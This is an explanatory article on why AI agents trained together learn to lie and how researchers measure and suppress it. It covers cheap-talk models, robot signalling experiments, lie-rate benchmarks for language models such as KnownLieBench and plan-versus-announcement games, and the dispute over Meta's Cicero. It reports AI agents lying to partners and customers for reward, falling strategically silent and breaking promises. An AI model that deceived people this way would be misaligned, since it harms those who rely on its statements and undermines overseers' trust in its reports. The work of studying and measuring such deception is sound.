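# Training interventions that suppress lying among co-trained AI agents

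## Why AI agents trained together learn to lie

Some AI agents, such as programs that bargain, trade or share a road, can learn by interacting with other agents that are learning at the same time, and they often exchange messages as they learn. When their interests differ, training can teach an agent to send false messages, because a false message sometimes earns more reward than a true one. Economists had worked out much of the logic before anyone trained neural networks to talk to each other. Roboticists and machine-learning researchers have since observed versions of this behaviour. There is less research on how to change the training to prevent it.

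AI agents are usually trained by reinforcement learning. An agent observes something, acts, and receives a number called a reward, and the learning algorithm then makes the actions that brought high reward more likely. The rule that maps what the agent observes to what it says and does is its policy, often a neural network. Agents are co-trained when two or more of them adjust their policies by learning from their interactions with one another. Chelărescu (2021), in *Deception in Social Learning*, a review of the field, points out that the best policy for each co-trained agent depends on the policies of the others, which keep changing. A common shortcut is to train each agent as if it were alone, treating the others as part of its environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, says this shortcut is exact while the other agents' policies stay fixed but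 fails once those agents learn too.

### A seller, a buyer and a free message

A small invented market illustrates the mechanism. A seller agent has an item that is equally likely to be good or bad, and it sees which. A buyer agent sees only a one-word message from the seller, "good" or "bad", and then either buys at a fixed price of 6 or declines. A good item is worth 10 to the buyer and a bad one is worth 0, so the buyer gains 4 or loses 6 on a purchase. The seller receives 6 for any sale and 0 otherwise. Each round has a new item, and earlier rounds affect the agents' choices only through the changes training has made to their policies.

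Suppose the seller and buyer start from an honest convention, perhaps one they learned on a task where they shared a reward. The seller sends "good" only for good items, and the buyer buys when it receives "good". On average the seller earns 3 per item and the buyer 2.

Reinforcement learning needs experiments, so now and then the seller tries the other message. With a good item in hand, the experiment loses a sale and the algorithm discourages it. With a bad item, the true message earns 0 and the false one earns 6. The algorithm therefore raises the probability of sending "good" for bad items, and it does so again after each successful attempt. Meanwhile the buyer's position worsens:

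| Share of bad items the seller calls "good" | Chance that an item called "good" is good | Buyer's average result from buying it | Seller's average income per item while the buyer still buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | +4 | 3 |
| One third | 75% | +1.5 | 4 |
| Two thirds | 60% | 0 | 5 |
| All | 50% | −1 | 6 |

While the seller misdescribes fewer than two thirds of its bad items, the buyer earns more on average by buying items described as "good" than by refusing them, so its reward doesn't train it to stop. Above two thirds, buying loses money on average, and the buyer's algorithm shifts it towards refusing. The seller's income then falls from nearly 6 towards zero.

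The seller keeps lying despite this loss. With a bad item, the true message earns 0 whatever the buyer does, while the false one earns 6 whenever the buyer still buys, so lying does better as long as any buying remains. The buyer's refusal results from thousands of earlier messages, and the reward for a single message reflects almost none of the resulting loss. Once buying stops altogether, the two agents, which had been making 3 and 2 per item, make nothing. Both messages then earn the seller 0, so its algorithm has no signal to learn from.

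When the seller sends "good" for a bad item, it lies, because the message contradicts what it knows at the time. A promise is a lie if it contradicts what the sender intends when making it. Deception is broader and means causing a false belief in another agent because doing so benefits the deceiver. It includes lies, misleading truths and some silences. Neither term has to imply malice or a plan. Both apply to the seller if its policy responds to the item's quality and training favoured the false message because of what the buyer did on receiving it.

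The channel in this market carries what economists call cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send, bind nobody and cannot be checked when received. Cheap talk always allows an outcome called babbling, in which messages have no connection to the facts and receivers ignore them. Garrido-Merchán explains why in terms of equilibrium, which is a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. If a game without messages gains a free channel, each of its equilibria survives, with babbling on the channel. A training run can end in babbling without having malfunctioned, and a wider channel or a better optimiser will not necessarily fix it.

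Free messages can work very well when the agents' rewards coincide. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, a sender sees whether the world is in state A or B, and both agents earn 1 if the receiver's action matches the state. A two-symbol code raises each agent's average reward from 0.5, which they would get by guessing, to 1, and neither has a reason to abandon it. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) surveys experiments in which sender and receiver networks, trained only on success at the game, learned to identify pictures using initially meaningless symbols. The agents in the survey's core examples shared their reward, so a false message would have lowered the sender's own reward.

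Lazaridou and Baroni also distinguish two requirements for a working channel: the sender's messages must reflect what it observes, and they must affect what the receiver does. In the market, messages can meet the first requirement without meeting the second. If a seller calls four in five of its bad items "good", hearing "good" still raises the chance that an item is good from 50% to about 56%. That increase is too small to make buying worthwhile, so the buyer ignores the message. Informativeness, meaning how much a message improves the receiver's knowledge of the fact it concerns, can therefore be above zero even when the message is of no use to anyone.

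### How much information survives a conflict of interest

The market is a harsh case because its seller wants a sale whatever the item is like. Most pairs of agents have partly overlapping interests. The standard analysis of that situation is Crawford and Sobel's mathematical model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), which involves no learning. In the model, an informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. The sender reveals only which range the truth lies in, and conveys less information as the two sides' interests diverge.

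In one version of the market, quality is a score between 0 and 1, with all scores equally likely. The buyer wants its estimate to match the true score, and the seller wants the estimate to exceed the true score by a fixed amount *b*, the bias. Each loses the square of the distance between the estimate and its own target. Exact reports cannot last because, if the buyer took them at face value, a seller with an item at 0.5 and a bias of 0.1 would report 0.6, and sellers with nearby scores would also add 0.1 to theirs.

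Truthful reporting can last if the reports are coarse. Suppose the seller has a bias of 0.1 and can say only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". The buyer's best estimates are the midpoints of those ranges, 0.15 and 0.65. A seller whose item scores 0.2 would like an estimate of 0.3. The true message makes the estimate 0.15 too low for the seller, and the false one makes it 0.35 too high, so the seller does better by telling the truth. The boundary is at 0.3 because a seller with that exact score is indifferent between the two messages.

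According to Garrido-Merchán, the number of ranges *N* in this version of the model is at most the largest whole number for which 2*bN*(N − 1) is less than 1. A bias of 0.05 allows three ranges, a bias of 0.1 allows two, and a bias of 0.25 allows only one, which is babbling. Vocabulary size does not appear in the formula, so giving such agents more symbols does not raise the limit. The claim that closer interests mean better information assumes that the agents settle on the most informative equilibrium, since babbling is always available too. The original proof contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, but the theorem was correct.

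Learning agents might never reach the equilibria that theory describes. Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, tested this by simulating Crawford and Sobel's game with two independent reinforcement learners, one as sender and one as receiver. The pair converged to equilibrium play, and the sender's messages were less informative when its bias was larger. This evidence comes from agents that were trained together, though their algorithms were simple and had no memory of past encounters.

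Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, pair a sender that learns with a receiver that does not. The sender uses Q-learning, a basic algorithm that keeps updating an estimate of what each message earns in each state. The receiver is assumed to know the sender's current policy and to respond optimally at every step. With no bias, a sender that began with meaningless messages ended, in 1,000 simulated runs, with at least 98% of the benefit of full honesty. With a bias above a small threshold, they prove that learning cannot settle on any of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria. Their simulations, at biases of 0.1 and 0.2, ended in permanent cycles. In each state below some cutoff, the sender learns to use the message that belongs to a slightly higher state, the receiver discounts that message, and the sender switches to another. The sender never stops exaggerating,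 but the receiver always knows by how much. Both sides did better than in the best equilibrium that Crawford and Sobel's theory allows.

So one pairing converges and the other provably cannot. The way the receiver adapts could explain the difference, and Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a receiver which lags behind the sender would get less information. Their receiver is close to the most favourable one possible, but the result still matters for measuring honesty. The same patterns appeared again when they anchored the messages to a natural vocabulary, either by adding a small cost for departing from it or by including a share of receivers that take messages literally. A seller that always adds a little to the score is lying by any literal standard, yet a buyer that knows how much to subtract learns nearly everything. The lie rate (the share of checkable messages that are lies), which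 researchers now also measure in language-model agents, can therefore be high even when the messages are highly informative.

### Robots that misled and robots that went dark

Experiments with evolved robots demonstrate this vividly. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, put simulated robots in groups of ten into an arena three metres square, with a food source and a poison source that both glowed red. A robot could tell them apart only at very close range. It gained a point for each time step at the food and lost one for each time step at the poison. Each robot could also emit blue light, without penalty, which the others could see. Only eight robots fitted around the food at once, so a robot that attracted others there risked being crowded out.

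Each robot's genome encoded the 30 connection strengths of the small neural network that controlled it, and the robot did not learn during its lifetime. After every generation, the experimenters copied the genomes of successful robots, with mutation and recombination, into the next. This is selection rather than reinforcement learning, but in both, behaviour that succeeds against the current partners becomes more frequent, and the partners change as well.

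Floreano and colleagues varied whether the ten robots in a colony were clones or unrelated, and whether selection favoured the best 20% of individual robots or all members of the best 20% of colonies. They ran each of the four combinations for 500 generations in 20 independent replicates of 100 colonies, along with control runs with the lights off. In machine-learning terms, clones resemble agents that share one policy, and colony-level selection resembles a team reward.

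In three of the four combinations, robots with working lights collected more than the controls did. Among clones under colony-level selection, robots in 12 replicates evolved to light up near the food and approach blue light. In the other 8, they evolved to light up near the poison, and in seven of those they also avoided blue light. Replicates that signalled at the food had an average score of about 260, compared with 197 for those that signalled at the poison. The exception was unrelated robots under individual selection, where each robot's success came at the others' expense. Those robots tended to emit light when they were far from the food, and in 17 of 20 replicates the others were still attracted to the light. These colonies did significantly worse than colonies without working lights.

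Floreano and colleagues suggest that robots kept approaching a light that misled them because approaching it had once helped them find food. In early generations the robots flashed at random, and since successful robots gathered at the food, more blue light came from there. Senders that lit up elsewhere then exploited the attraction to blue light. This explanation is partly a reconstruction, though a further experiment that forced robots to flash at random did produce the attraction. Linking the agents' fortunes through either shared genes or shared selection was enough to prevent this outcome.

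Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, looked more closely at the competitive case, again with 100 groups of ten robots over 500 generations and 20 replicates. They scored how well the direction of blue light predicted the direction of the food, from 0 (no connection) to 1 (a perfect one). When they forced every robot to flash at random, the score rose because robots gathered at the food, and over the generations the others evolved to approach the light. When flashing could evolve, the score peaked at 0.12 in generation 16, then dropped steeply until about generation 46 because the robots had begun to switch off their lights, especially near the food.

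Some robots kept emitting light near the food. In the last ten generations, 61.5% emitted none there, but 11.2% still did for more than half of the time they spent there. Mitri and colleagues explain this by the strength of selection. Emitting light near the food harms a robot only if others respond to it. As the light became less informative, the robots responded to it less, so a robot that lit up near the food attracted fewer others and lost less. Selection against emitting light there therefore weakened until random mutation was strong enough to balance it. For the same reason, the seller's algorithm in the market stops getting a training signal once the buyer has stopped buying.

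The direct evidence for this explanation is modest. The correlation between the robots' attraction to light and the pressure to suppress it averaged 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 replicates. To check whether mutation alone was sustaining the signalling, Mitri and colleagues also cut the mutation rate a hundredfold halfway through. Signalling near the food fell by a third, but the information score did not fall. The robots had also become better at finding food and crowded around it more, so their lights still revealed its location even though each robot signalled less.

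National Geographic reported the 2009 experiment as *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, but most of those robots stopped sending a true signal rather than sending a false one. The 2007 robots that lit up away from the food came closer to lying, insofar as the robots that saw their blue light had come to take it as a sign of food. Economists also distinguish withholding information from lying in their models. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes one family of models in which agents can withhold information but cannot falsify it, and another, beginning with Crawford and Sobel, in which they can say anything.

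The distinction matters in practice because a lie makes a claim that someone can check against the facts, while silence makes no claim, and whether it deceives depends on what the receiver had reason to expect. A designer who penalised every false message would find nothing to penalise in a robot that keeps its light off, and the other robots would be no better informed. In the market, a seller with a third option of sending nothing could obey a ban on false statements and still never disclose a bad item.

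### How receivers learn scepticism

Receivers adapt too. In the 2009 experiment, the robots' attraction to blue light fell between generations 36 and 200, after the light had become less reliable. At the end, about a third of the robots avoided blue light, while roughly another third were attracted to it more than twice as strongly as average.

Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, follow deception and scepticism through several rounds of move and countermove. Their agents have a theory of mind, meaning that each models how the other reasons and plans against it. The evidence comes from a computed model in which the agents work out their best actions from assumptions about each other, and no weights are trained. The roles in the market above are also reversed, so the buyer misleads through its actions rather than its words,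 and the seller becomes sceptical.

The buyer first walks to an apple or an orange, which are at different distances, and eats it. The seller watches, infers which fruit the buyer prefers, and sets prices for a second purchase. A naive buyer takes whichever fruit offers the better balance of taste and walking distance. If the seller expects this and sees the buyer walk eight steps for the apple, it can infer that the apple is worth about eight to the buyer and price it just below that.

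A buyer that models this seller will make the seller's inference unreliable. When the apple is very close, the buyer takes it even if it much prefers oranges, because going for an orange would reveal its preference and raise the price later. A seller that models this buyer entirely ignores the choice of a nearby apple, because every buyer would now make it, but still learns from the choice of a distant apple, because a buyer would have to travel far to fake that preference. A still more sophisticated buyer can deceive this seller only slightly, mostly when the two fruits are about equally far away, and otherwise acts much like the previous buyer.

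Selective scepticism of this kind limits what a liar can gain, but it does not restore the information that honest conduct would have carried. When the buyer in the market learns to refuse everything, it avoids bad items but also misses every good one, and an honest seller would have no way to show its honesty. Scepticism can also be misplaced. Alon and colleagues note from related work that agents lose reward when they assume too much cunning in a naive partner and stop trusting it. They trace the deception to conflicting rewards combined with theory of mind, the ability to model a partner, which does not produce deception on its own.

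### What an intervention can change

Four quantities determine whether training moves the seller towards lying when it holds a bad item, and a designer can influence each of them.

In the market, a seller gains 6 from lying, the price of a sale it would otherwise not make. In the robot experiments, making colony members clones or selecting whole colonies reduced the gain from lying, because a robot that misled its group then harmed its own lineage. Charging more for false messages than for true ones also reduces the gain, and economists call a message made credible this way a costly signal.

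If other agents discover a lie only after the sale, lying stops being profitable when the chance of discovery multiplied by the loss on discovery exceeds 6. If they discover one lie in three, the loss has to be more than 18. Discovery before the buyer pays also cancels the sale, so at the same rate a loss of just over 12 is enough. The seller has to face this chance and this loss during training, because the algorithm reinforces an undiscovered lie exactly as it reinforces an honest sale.

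How much a message influences the receiver depends on what the receiver already knows. In the market, half of all items are good, and the buyer keeps buying until the seller misdescribes two thirds of the bad ones. If the buyer knows that only 30% of items are good, it stops once the seller misdescribes more than two in seven of the bad ones. A buyer that had seen the seller's record, or could inspect its policy before paying, would not need to learn the lie rate from its own losses.

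## Measuring lying before any intervention

To tell whether an intervention reduced lying, a designer needs to know how much the agents would have lied without the intervention. The designer measures this baseline by having the same agents play the same game with the same partners for the same number of rounds, and scoring them by the same rules. Scoring is the hard part, because a transcript records only what an agent said and did, and very different histories can produce the same transcript.

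To tell lies from mistakes and changed plans, the designer needs a record of what the agent knew and intended when it sent a message. Suppose the seller from the market calls a bad item "good". It lied if it saw that the item was bad, but it made a mistake if its sensor misread the item. If the seller promises delivery on Tuesday and nothing arrives, it lied if it never intended to deliver, but it may have promised honestly and changed its plan when a better offer came in on Monday. A seller can also mislead with a true statement, for example by saying that no customer has ever returned the item when no customer has ever bought one. To identify such cases, the designer also needs some evidence of what the receiver believed after the message.

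Researchers have collected such records mostly from language models that adapt through prompts and memory, or from models trained without other agents. Those lie rates are not baselines for co-trained agents, but researchers can reuse the methods.

### A causal definition of deception

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Toni and colleagues, 2023) proposes a formal definition of deception for learning agents, using structural causal games, which are diagrams of how the variables and decisions in a game influence one another. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) states the definition as three conditions. One agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the first agent does not believe it.

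The paper's example is a war game. A defender knows whether its army is strong or weak, and either defends or retreats. The attacker does best to attack only when the defender retreats. The defender therefore defends even when it is weak, and the attacker wrongly takes it to be strong. To test whether the defender intended to prevent the attack, we fix the attacker's policy at never attacking and work out what the defender would choose. It would retreat when weak, so it defended to prevent the attack. The same test works on the seller. If the buyer always bought, the seller would earn nothing extra by calling a bad item "good", so it sent the false message to make the sale.

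These definitions of belief and intention refer only to behaviour, so an experimenter can apply them to a neural network by rerunning the game with one thing changed. A mistake does not count as deception, because the agent believes its own claim. A misleading truth can count, since none of the conditions requires a false message. Some lies don't count because they cause no false belief. For example, the sender studied by Calvano and colleagues exaggerates, but its receiver is left with no false belief. A baseline therefore needs separate counts of lies and of the false beliefs they cause.

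### Recording plans, announcements and actions

For promises, the designer needs to know what the agent intends when it speaks. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) approximated this by asking agents for their plans. Groups of five language models played repeated games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan stating what it intended to do, what it would announce and how it would react to the others. The agents then made public announcements in a fixed order, each seeing the earlier ones, and chose their real actions after seeing all the announcements. After the round, they saw the results and rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and those ratings were included in their next planning prompt.

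Shi and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick without adjusting their weights. They ran 126 combinations of game, models and speaking order, 20 times each. In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split a bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive dish at the others' cost. Everyone earns 3 if all order cheaply and 2 if all order expensively, but a lone expensive diner earns 6.80 and leaves the rest with 1.80. In El Farol, a bar is worth visiting only if fewer than half the agents go. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, everyone loses unless at least one agent gives up its own gain. In the other three games, each agent chooses a number from 0 to 5: fish to catch from a shared lake, tokens to put into a public pool, or effort to put into a project whose reward depends on the lowest effort (Weakest Link).

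The three records yield two different rates. An announcement is broken if the action differs from it, and it is a lie if it contradicts the private plan. Adding up the categories that Shi and colleagues report gives both, for groups made up of a single model:

| Model and game | Announcements broken | Announcements that contradicted the plan |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% | 96.6% |
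| Llama 4 Maverick, El Farol | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.2, El Farol | 49.3% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, El Farol | 36.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Volunteer's Dilemma | 61.9% | 28.7% |

Where the rates were highest, the agents had planned to break nearly every announcement they broke. Elsewhere, counting broken announcements can overstate or understate lying. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, more than half of the announcements that Claude agents broke matched their plans when they made them, so they were not lies. In El Farol, Claude agents often announced something they did not plan to do, then did it after hearing from the others. A count of broken announcements misses those lies.

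The rates also depended heavily on the game, so a baseline from one game is a poor guide to another. GPT-5.2 broke 15.3% of its announcements in Weakest Link and 96.7% in the Diner's Dilemma. Claude ranged from 0% to 61.9%, and Llama from about 10% to 98.6%. The paper's summary gives a range of 0% to 98.6% "for the same model", but the 0% is Claude's and the 98.6% is Llama's.

Lie rates can also fall without any intervention. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude agents broke all of their announcements in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. Their earnings stayed at about 2 throughout, so they kept ordering the expensive dish but mostly stopped claiming they wouldn't. In the public pool game, GPT-5.2's rate of broken announcements fell from 97% to 1% by the ninth round, while its earnings settled at the level that comes from contributing nothing. A designer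 who introduced a penalty after the first round and compared lie rates before and after would have attributed these declines to the penalty. Measuring the penalty's effect requires a control group that plays the same number of rounds without it.

The lie rate also does not show who loses. Llama agents broke 98.4% of their announcements in the Diner's Dilemma, about the same share as GPT-5.2 agents, but they announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one. They earned 2.99 each, compared with 2.00 for the GPT-5.2 agents.

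The choice of partners also matters. A single Llama agent that announced first earned an average of 0.82 per round when playing with four GPT-5.2 agents, who averaged 2.37. With four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. Shi and colleagues think Llama treated announcements as commitments while the other models treated them as cheap talk. This is plausible, but it doesn't obviously explain a result in their appendix, where two Llama agents earned 2.85 more than the three GPT-5.2 agents they played with.

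The method's main weakness is that the plans are text the models wrote on request. The planning prompt asks separately what the agent will do and what it will announce, which may itself suggest that the two can differ, and the final prompt shows the agent its plan again. The same group (Shi, Zhang and colleagues) raised this worry in a follow-up. *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* put GPT-5.4 agents in a resource-gathering simulation whose prompts never mentioned deception or strategy. Even so, 28.65% of messages were deceptive when the agents' goals were fully aligned, and 21.65% were when they competed. So the prompts in the earlier games don't explain all of the deception, and language models can deceive without conflicting goals.

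With co-trained networks, experimenters can copy an agent's policy when it makes an announcement and run the copy forward many times to see which action the agent would most often have taken, so they don't need to rely on self-report.

### Checking that the agent knew the truth

When an agent makes a false claim about facts, it is usually either lying or mistaken, and a record of its plans doesn't help tell which. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (August 2026) addresses this problem with a benchmark called KnownLieBench. A language model plays a customer-service agent in one of eight domains, such as airline refunds or debt collection. In 64 of the 112 cases, a written rule entitles the customer to what they ask for, and in the other 48 the agent would be right to refuse.

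Before each conversation, with no customer present and nothing at stake, the researchers give the model the policy and the customer's record and ask what the customer is entitled to. They score the conversation for lying only if the model answers correctly and the customer has the entitlement. The model then talks to a simulated customer under one of three instructions. The control instruction is to resolve the request accurately. The second adds a private business target that favours refusal, without mentioning lying. The third is to deny the entitlement and invent a reason. A separate judge model counts a lie only when it can quote the tested model's false claim.

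Under the control instruction, none of the 16 models with reported results made false claims in more than 2.1% of scored conversations, so the higher rates under a business target are unlikely to come from ignorance. When given the target, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 almost never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in just over half of the conversations. The models ranked differently when told to lie. Gemini 2.5 Flash lied in 9% to 16% of conversations when given only the target and in 86% to 88% when told to lie. A test that instructs agents to lie therefore measures ability or obedience more than inclination.

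The knowledge check covers only the entitlement itself. An agent can pass it and then invent a fee or a deadline, which the judge also counts as a lie. In about a third of the conversations with uninstructed lies, the agent told the customer at some point about the option they were entitled to. Leaving those conversations out lowers the average lie rate for the 15 models with saved transcripts from 21.9% to 14.7%.

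The researchers also tried to change the lie rate by training Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on its own conversations. Under the business target, it lied 51% of the time. Fine-tuning it on conversations that ended with the customer getting the remedy cut the rate to 40%. The 95% interval for the drop was 3 to 18 percentage points. No other training run clearly changed how often the model lied.

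One of those other runs shows that relying on lie counts can mislead. The researchers fine-tuned the model on conversations that the judge had marked as free of lies. Its lie rate under the business target hardly changed, from 47% to 45%, but in control conversations, where the model had no incentive to lie, the share of its lies that succeeded rose from 41% to 76%. Selecting conversations with lies had almost the same effect, so the researchers attribute the rise to fine-tuning on these conversations in general rather than to the direction of the reward.

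The size of that rise is uncertain, with an interval of 11 to 62 points. In most domains a lie succeeds only if the customer neither catches it nor gets the remedy, so the model may have told more convincing lies or refused more remedies. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* takes its detection rates from conversations with the business target, so they can't be used to tell which of these happened. The model was also trained alone against a fixed customer, and the same judge selected its training data and scored the results.

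Whether a lie succeeds also depends on the receiver. Among the 11 models that lied most, the lie rate stayed near 38% whether the simulated customer began with low or high trust, but the share of lies that succeeded rose from about 18% with low trust to 58% with high trust. Co-trained receivers change during training, so a sender's lies can start or stop working even if the sender stays the same.

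### The dispute over Cicero

Cicero, a system that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, prompted a dispute over whether a changed plan counts as deception. Diplomacy players make and break alliances by talking before they submit their moves, and nothing they say is binding.

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) reports that Cicero's makers described it as "largely honest and helpful" and said it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. They had trained it on a subset of dialogue selected for truthfulness, and trained it to send messages that matched the moves it expected to make. This standard covers the agent's intentions when it sends a message, so an agent can meet it perfectly and still change its mind later and attack an ally.

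Park and colleagues went through the game transcripts and concluded that the claims made by Cicero's makers were false. Some of their cases are betrayals that a change of plan could explain, such as when Cicero agreed with England on a demilitarised zone and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. Their best case is harder to explain that way, because Cicero, playing France, arranged with Germany to invade the North Sea before promising to defend England if anyone invaded it. Cicero then told Germany that they were ready to attack. Still, the transcripts show the order of the messages, not the moves Cicero was planning when it wrote each one.

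Park and colleagues also cite a message in which Cicero explained a ten-minute outage by saying it was on the phone with its girlfriend. The statement is false, but calling it a lie in the sense used here would require evidence that the system had information about why it was offline. Their definition of deception doesn't require that. It covers any systematic production of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth.

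*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) compared Cicero with people over 24 games. It used a language parser to extract promised moves from messages and checked them against the moves players submitted. Cicero broke a commitment in 0.76% of its messages to humans, and humans did so in 1.5% of their messages to each other. Yet human players marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other humans. They were poor at spotting lies, identifying five of the 45 that other humans admitted telling them.

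These counts included uncommunicated changes of plan, even those not intended to deceive, because the listener may act on the outdated promise. At most, the counts show that Cicero broke fewer of the promises the software could find than people did, which doesn't establish that it lied less. Even this is uncertain, because only about half of the messages the software flagged in a validation sample were broken commitments.

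Some of the evidence needed to go further already exists. Cicero writes its messages from a set of planned moves, and Wongkamjan and colleagues logged its plans from before each negotiation, but they used them to measure persuasion, not to classify broken promises. Comparing every message with the plan behind it would show which promises were false from the start and which Cicero later abandoned. It wouldn't settle whether an agent should warn its partner when the plan changes. A designer has to decide that before training, because the partner loses as much either way and a penalty for broken promises will also punish agents that were honest when they spoke.

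### Lie rate, success rate and informativeness

An invented example shows how to turn such records into a baseline. An agent plays 20 rounds, contributing to a shared project in ten and keeping its money in the other ten. It may announce its choice before each round. Its recorded plan always matches what it then does, so every false announcement is a lie. The table shows the agent before an intervention and two possible results afterwards.

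| | Baseline | Fewer lies, all believed | Mostly silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced "contribute", contributed | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Announced "keep", kept | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Announced "contribute", kept | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Announced nothing, contributed | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Announced nothing, kept | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Lies the partner believed | 4 | 5 | none sent |
| **Lie rate** | 6 of 20 (30%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 0 of 2 (0%) |
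| **Success rate of lies** | 4 of 6 (67%) | 5 of 5 (100%) | undefined |
| **Informativeness** | 20 points | 25 points | 5 points |

Informativeness here is how much an agent's messages improve a partner's best possible predictions of its actions. Without any messages, a partner that always guesses "contribute" is right in 10 rounds out of 20 (50%). With the baseline agent's messages, a partner that knows the agent's habits can be right in 14 (70%), made up of the ten rounds in which the agent contributed and the four in which it announced "keep". The agent's informativeness is therefore 20 percentage points. Messages can be informative without being literally true, since a partner can learn to decode consistent lies.

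In the second column the agent lies less often and its messages are more informative, but it fools its partner five times instead of four. Of the three measures, only the success rate shows this.

The mostly silent agent has the lowest possible lie rate, but its partner can now predict its choice in only 11 of 20 rounds, barely better than guessing. This is because the agent falls silent as often before contributing as before keeping its money. If it fell silent only before keeping its money, the partner could learn what the silence meant. The partner is now worse informed than when the agent lied in 30% of its messages, so a designer who looked only at the lie rate would wrongly call this training a success.

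*The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), a master's thesis, covers both the repeated games and a simulation with free-form talk. In the simulation, the language-model agents' planned deception took the form of strategic silence, which a message-by-message count cannot detect. To detect it, an experimenter has to log what each agent knew in every round, including the rounds in which the agent sent nothing.

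## Repeated play and punishment of broken promises

In the market described earlier, a false message earned the seller 6, and the seller faced no penalty in later rounds. If the same two agents meet again and the buyer remembers the lie, the buyer can punish the seller by refusing to deal with it. Economists have a simple condition for when this threat makes honesty more profitable than lying. Experiments show mixed results on whether learning agents come to make such threats or respond to them.

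### When a lie stops paying

Suppose two agents exchange promises every round, and each earns 4 per round while both keep them. An agent that breaks its promise earns 7 in that round. Its partner then permanently stops cooperating, which leaves the agent with 3 per round. By lying, the agent gains *g* = 3 in the current round and loses *L* = 1 in every later round.

A reinforcement learner usually counts later rewards for less than immediate ones. If it gives the next round a weight of *d*, between 0 and 1, it gives the round after that a weight of *d*², and so on. The lie therefore costs *L* × (*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …). Call the sum in brackets *S*. Everything after the first term is *S* multiplied by *d*, so *S* = *d* + *dS*, which gives *S* = *d*/(1 − *d*). The lie is unprofitable if

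*g* ≤ *L* × *d*/(1 − *d*).

With *g* = 3 and *L* = 1, *d* must be at least 0.75. In the market, a seller gains 6 by lying about a bad item and earns an average of 3 per item by being honest. If the buyer discovers the lie after paying and never buys again, honesty earns at least as much as lying once *d* reaches two thirds.

The weight *d* is the algorithm's discount factor multiplied by the probability that the agents meet again. A discount factor of 0.95 and an 80% chance of another round give 0.76, which is just enough in the first example. If the partner discovers only one lie in three, the expected loss is a third as large, and the minimum *d* rises to 0.9.

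Punishment can deter lying without lasting forever. At *d* = 0.9, four rounds of punishment reduce the liar's payoff by 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66, or about 3.1, which exceeds the gain of 3. A short punishment is useful when agents sometimes break promises by mistake, because a permanent one would end cooperation after the first accident.

Simulated learners have sometimes behaved consistently with the condition. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes one study in which raising the discount factor enlarged clusters of cooperating agents until every agent cooperated.

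### A known last round

Now suppose the agents know that they will meet exactly ten times. A lie in round ten gains 3 and cannot be punished, because no rounds follow. If both agents can work this out, neither believes a promise in round ten. Cooperation in round ten will then fail whatever happens in round nine, so threatening to withdraw it cannot deter a lie in round nine, and promises in that round are worthless too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, and to a game of a hundred rounds.

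A designer can avoid this by making the end unpredictable. If every round has an 80% chance of leading to another, the agents never know that they are in the last one.

The unravelling also depends on both agents reasoning back from the end. If one agent punishes lies but does not foresee the end, the other does best to break only its last promise, so it would look honest for almost the whole game. In the example, this holds whenever *d* is at least 0.75.

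### Why learners can miss the honest outcome

Honesty can be an equilibrium under this condition, but babbling is always one too. According to the folk theorem, a standard result about repeated games, a game with no fixed end can have infinitely many equilibria. The theorem does not determine which one a pair of learners will reach.

Researchers mostly study this problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two agents independently cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The basic game has no messages, but breaking a promise to a partner that keeps its own is a form of defection.

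In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent receives −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector receives 0 and its victim −3. Defecting on a cooperator therefore gains 1 once but can lose 1 in every later round, so cooperation can be the better choice once the discount factor *d* reaches 0.5. The experiment used 0.96, which makes the later losses add up to 24 times the gain. Ordinary learners still defected, averaging −1.98 per round over 50 runs. Noisy estimates can't explain this, because the agents had the exact gradient of their long-run reward at every step.

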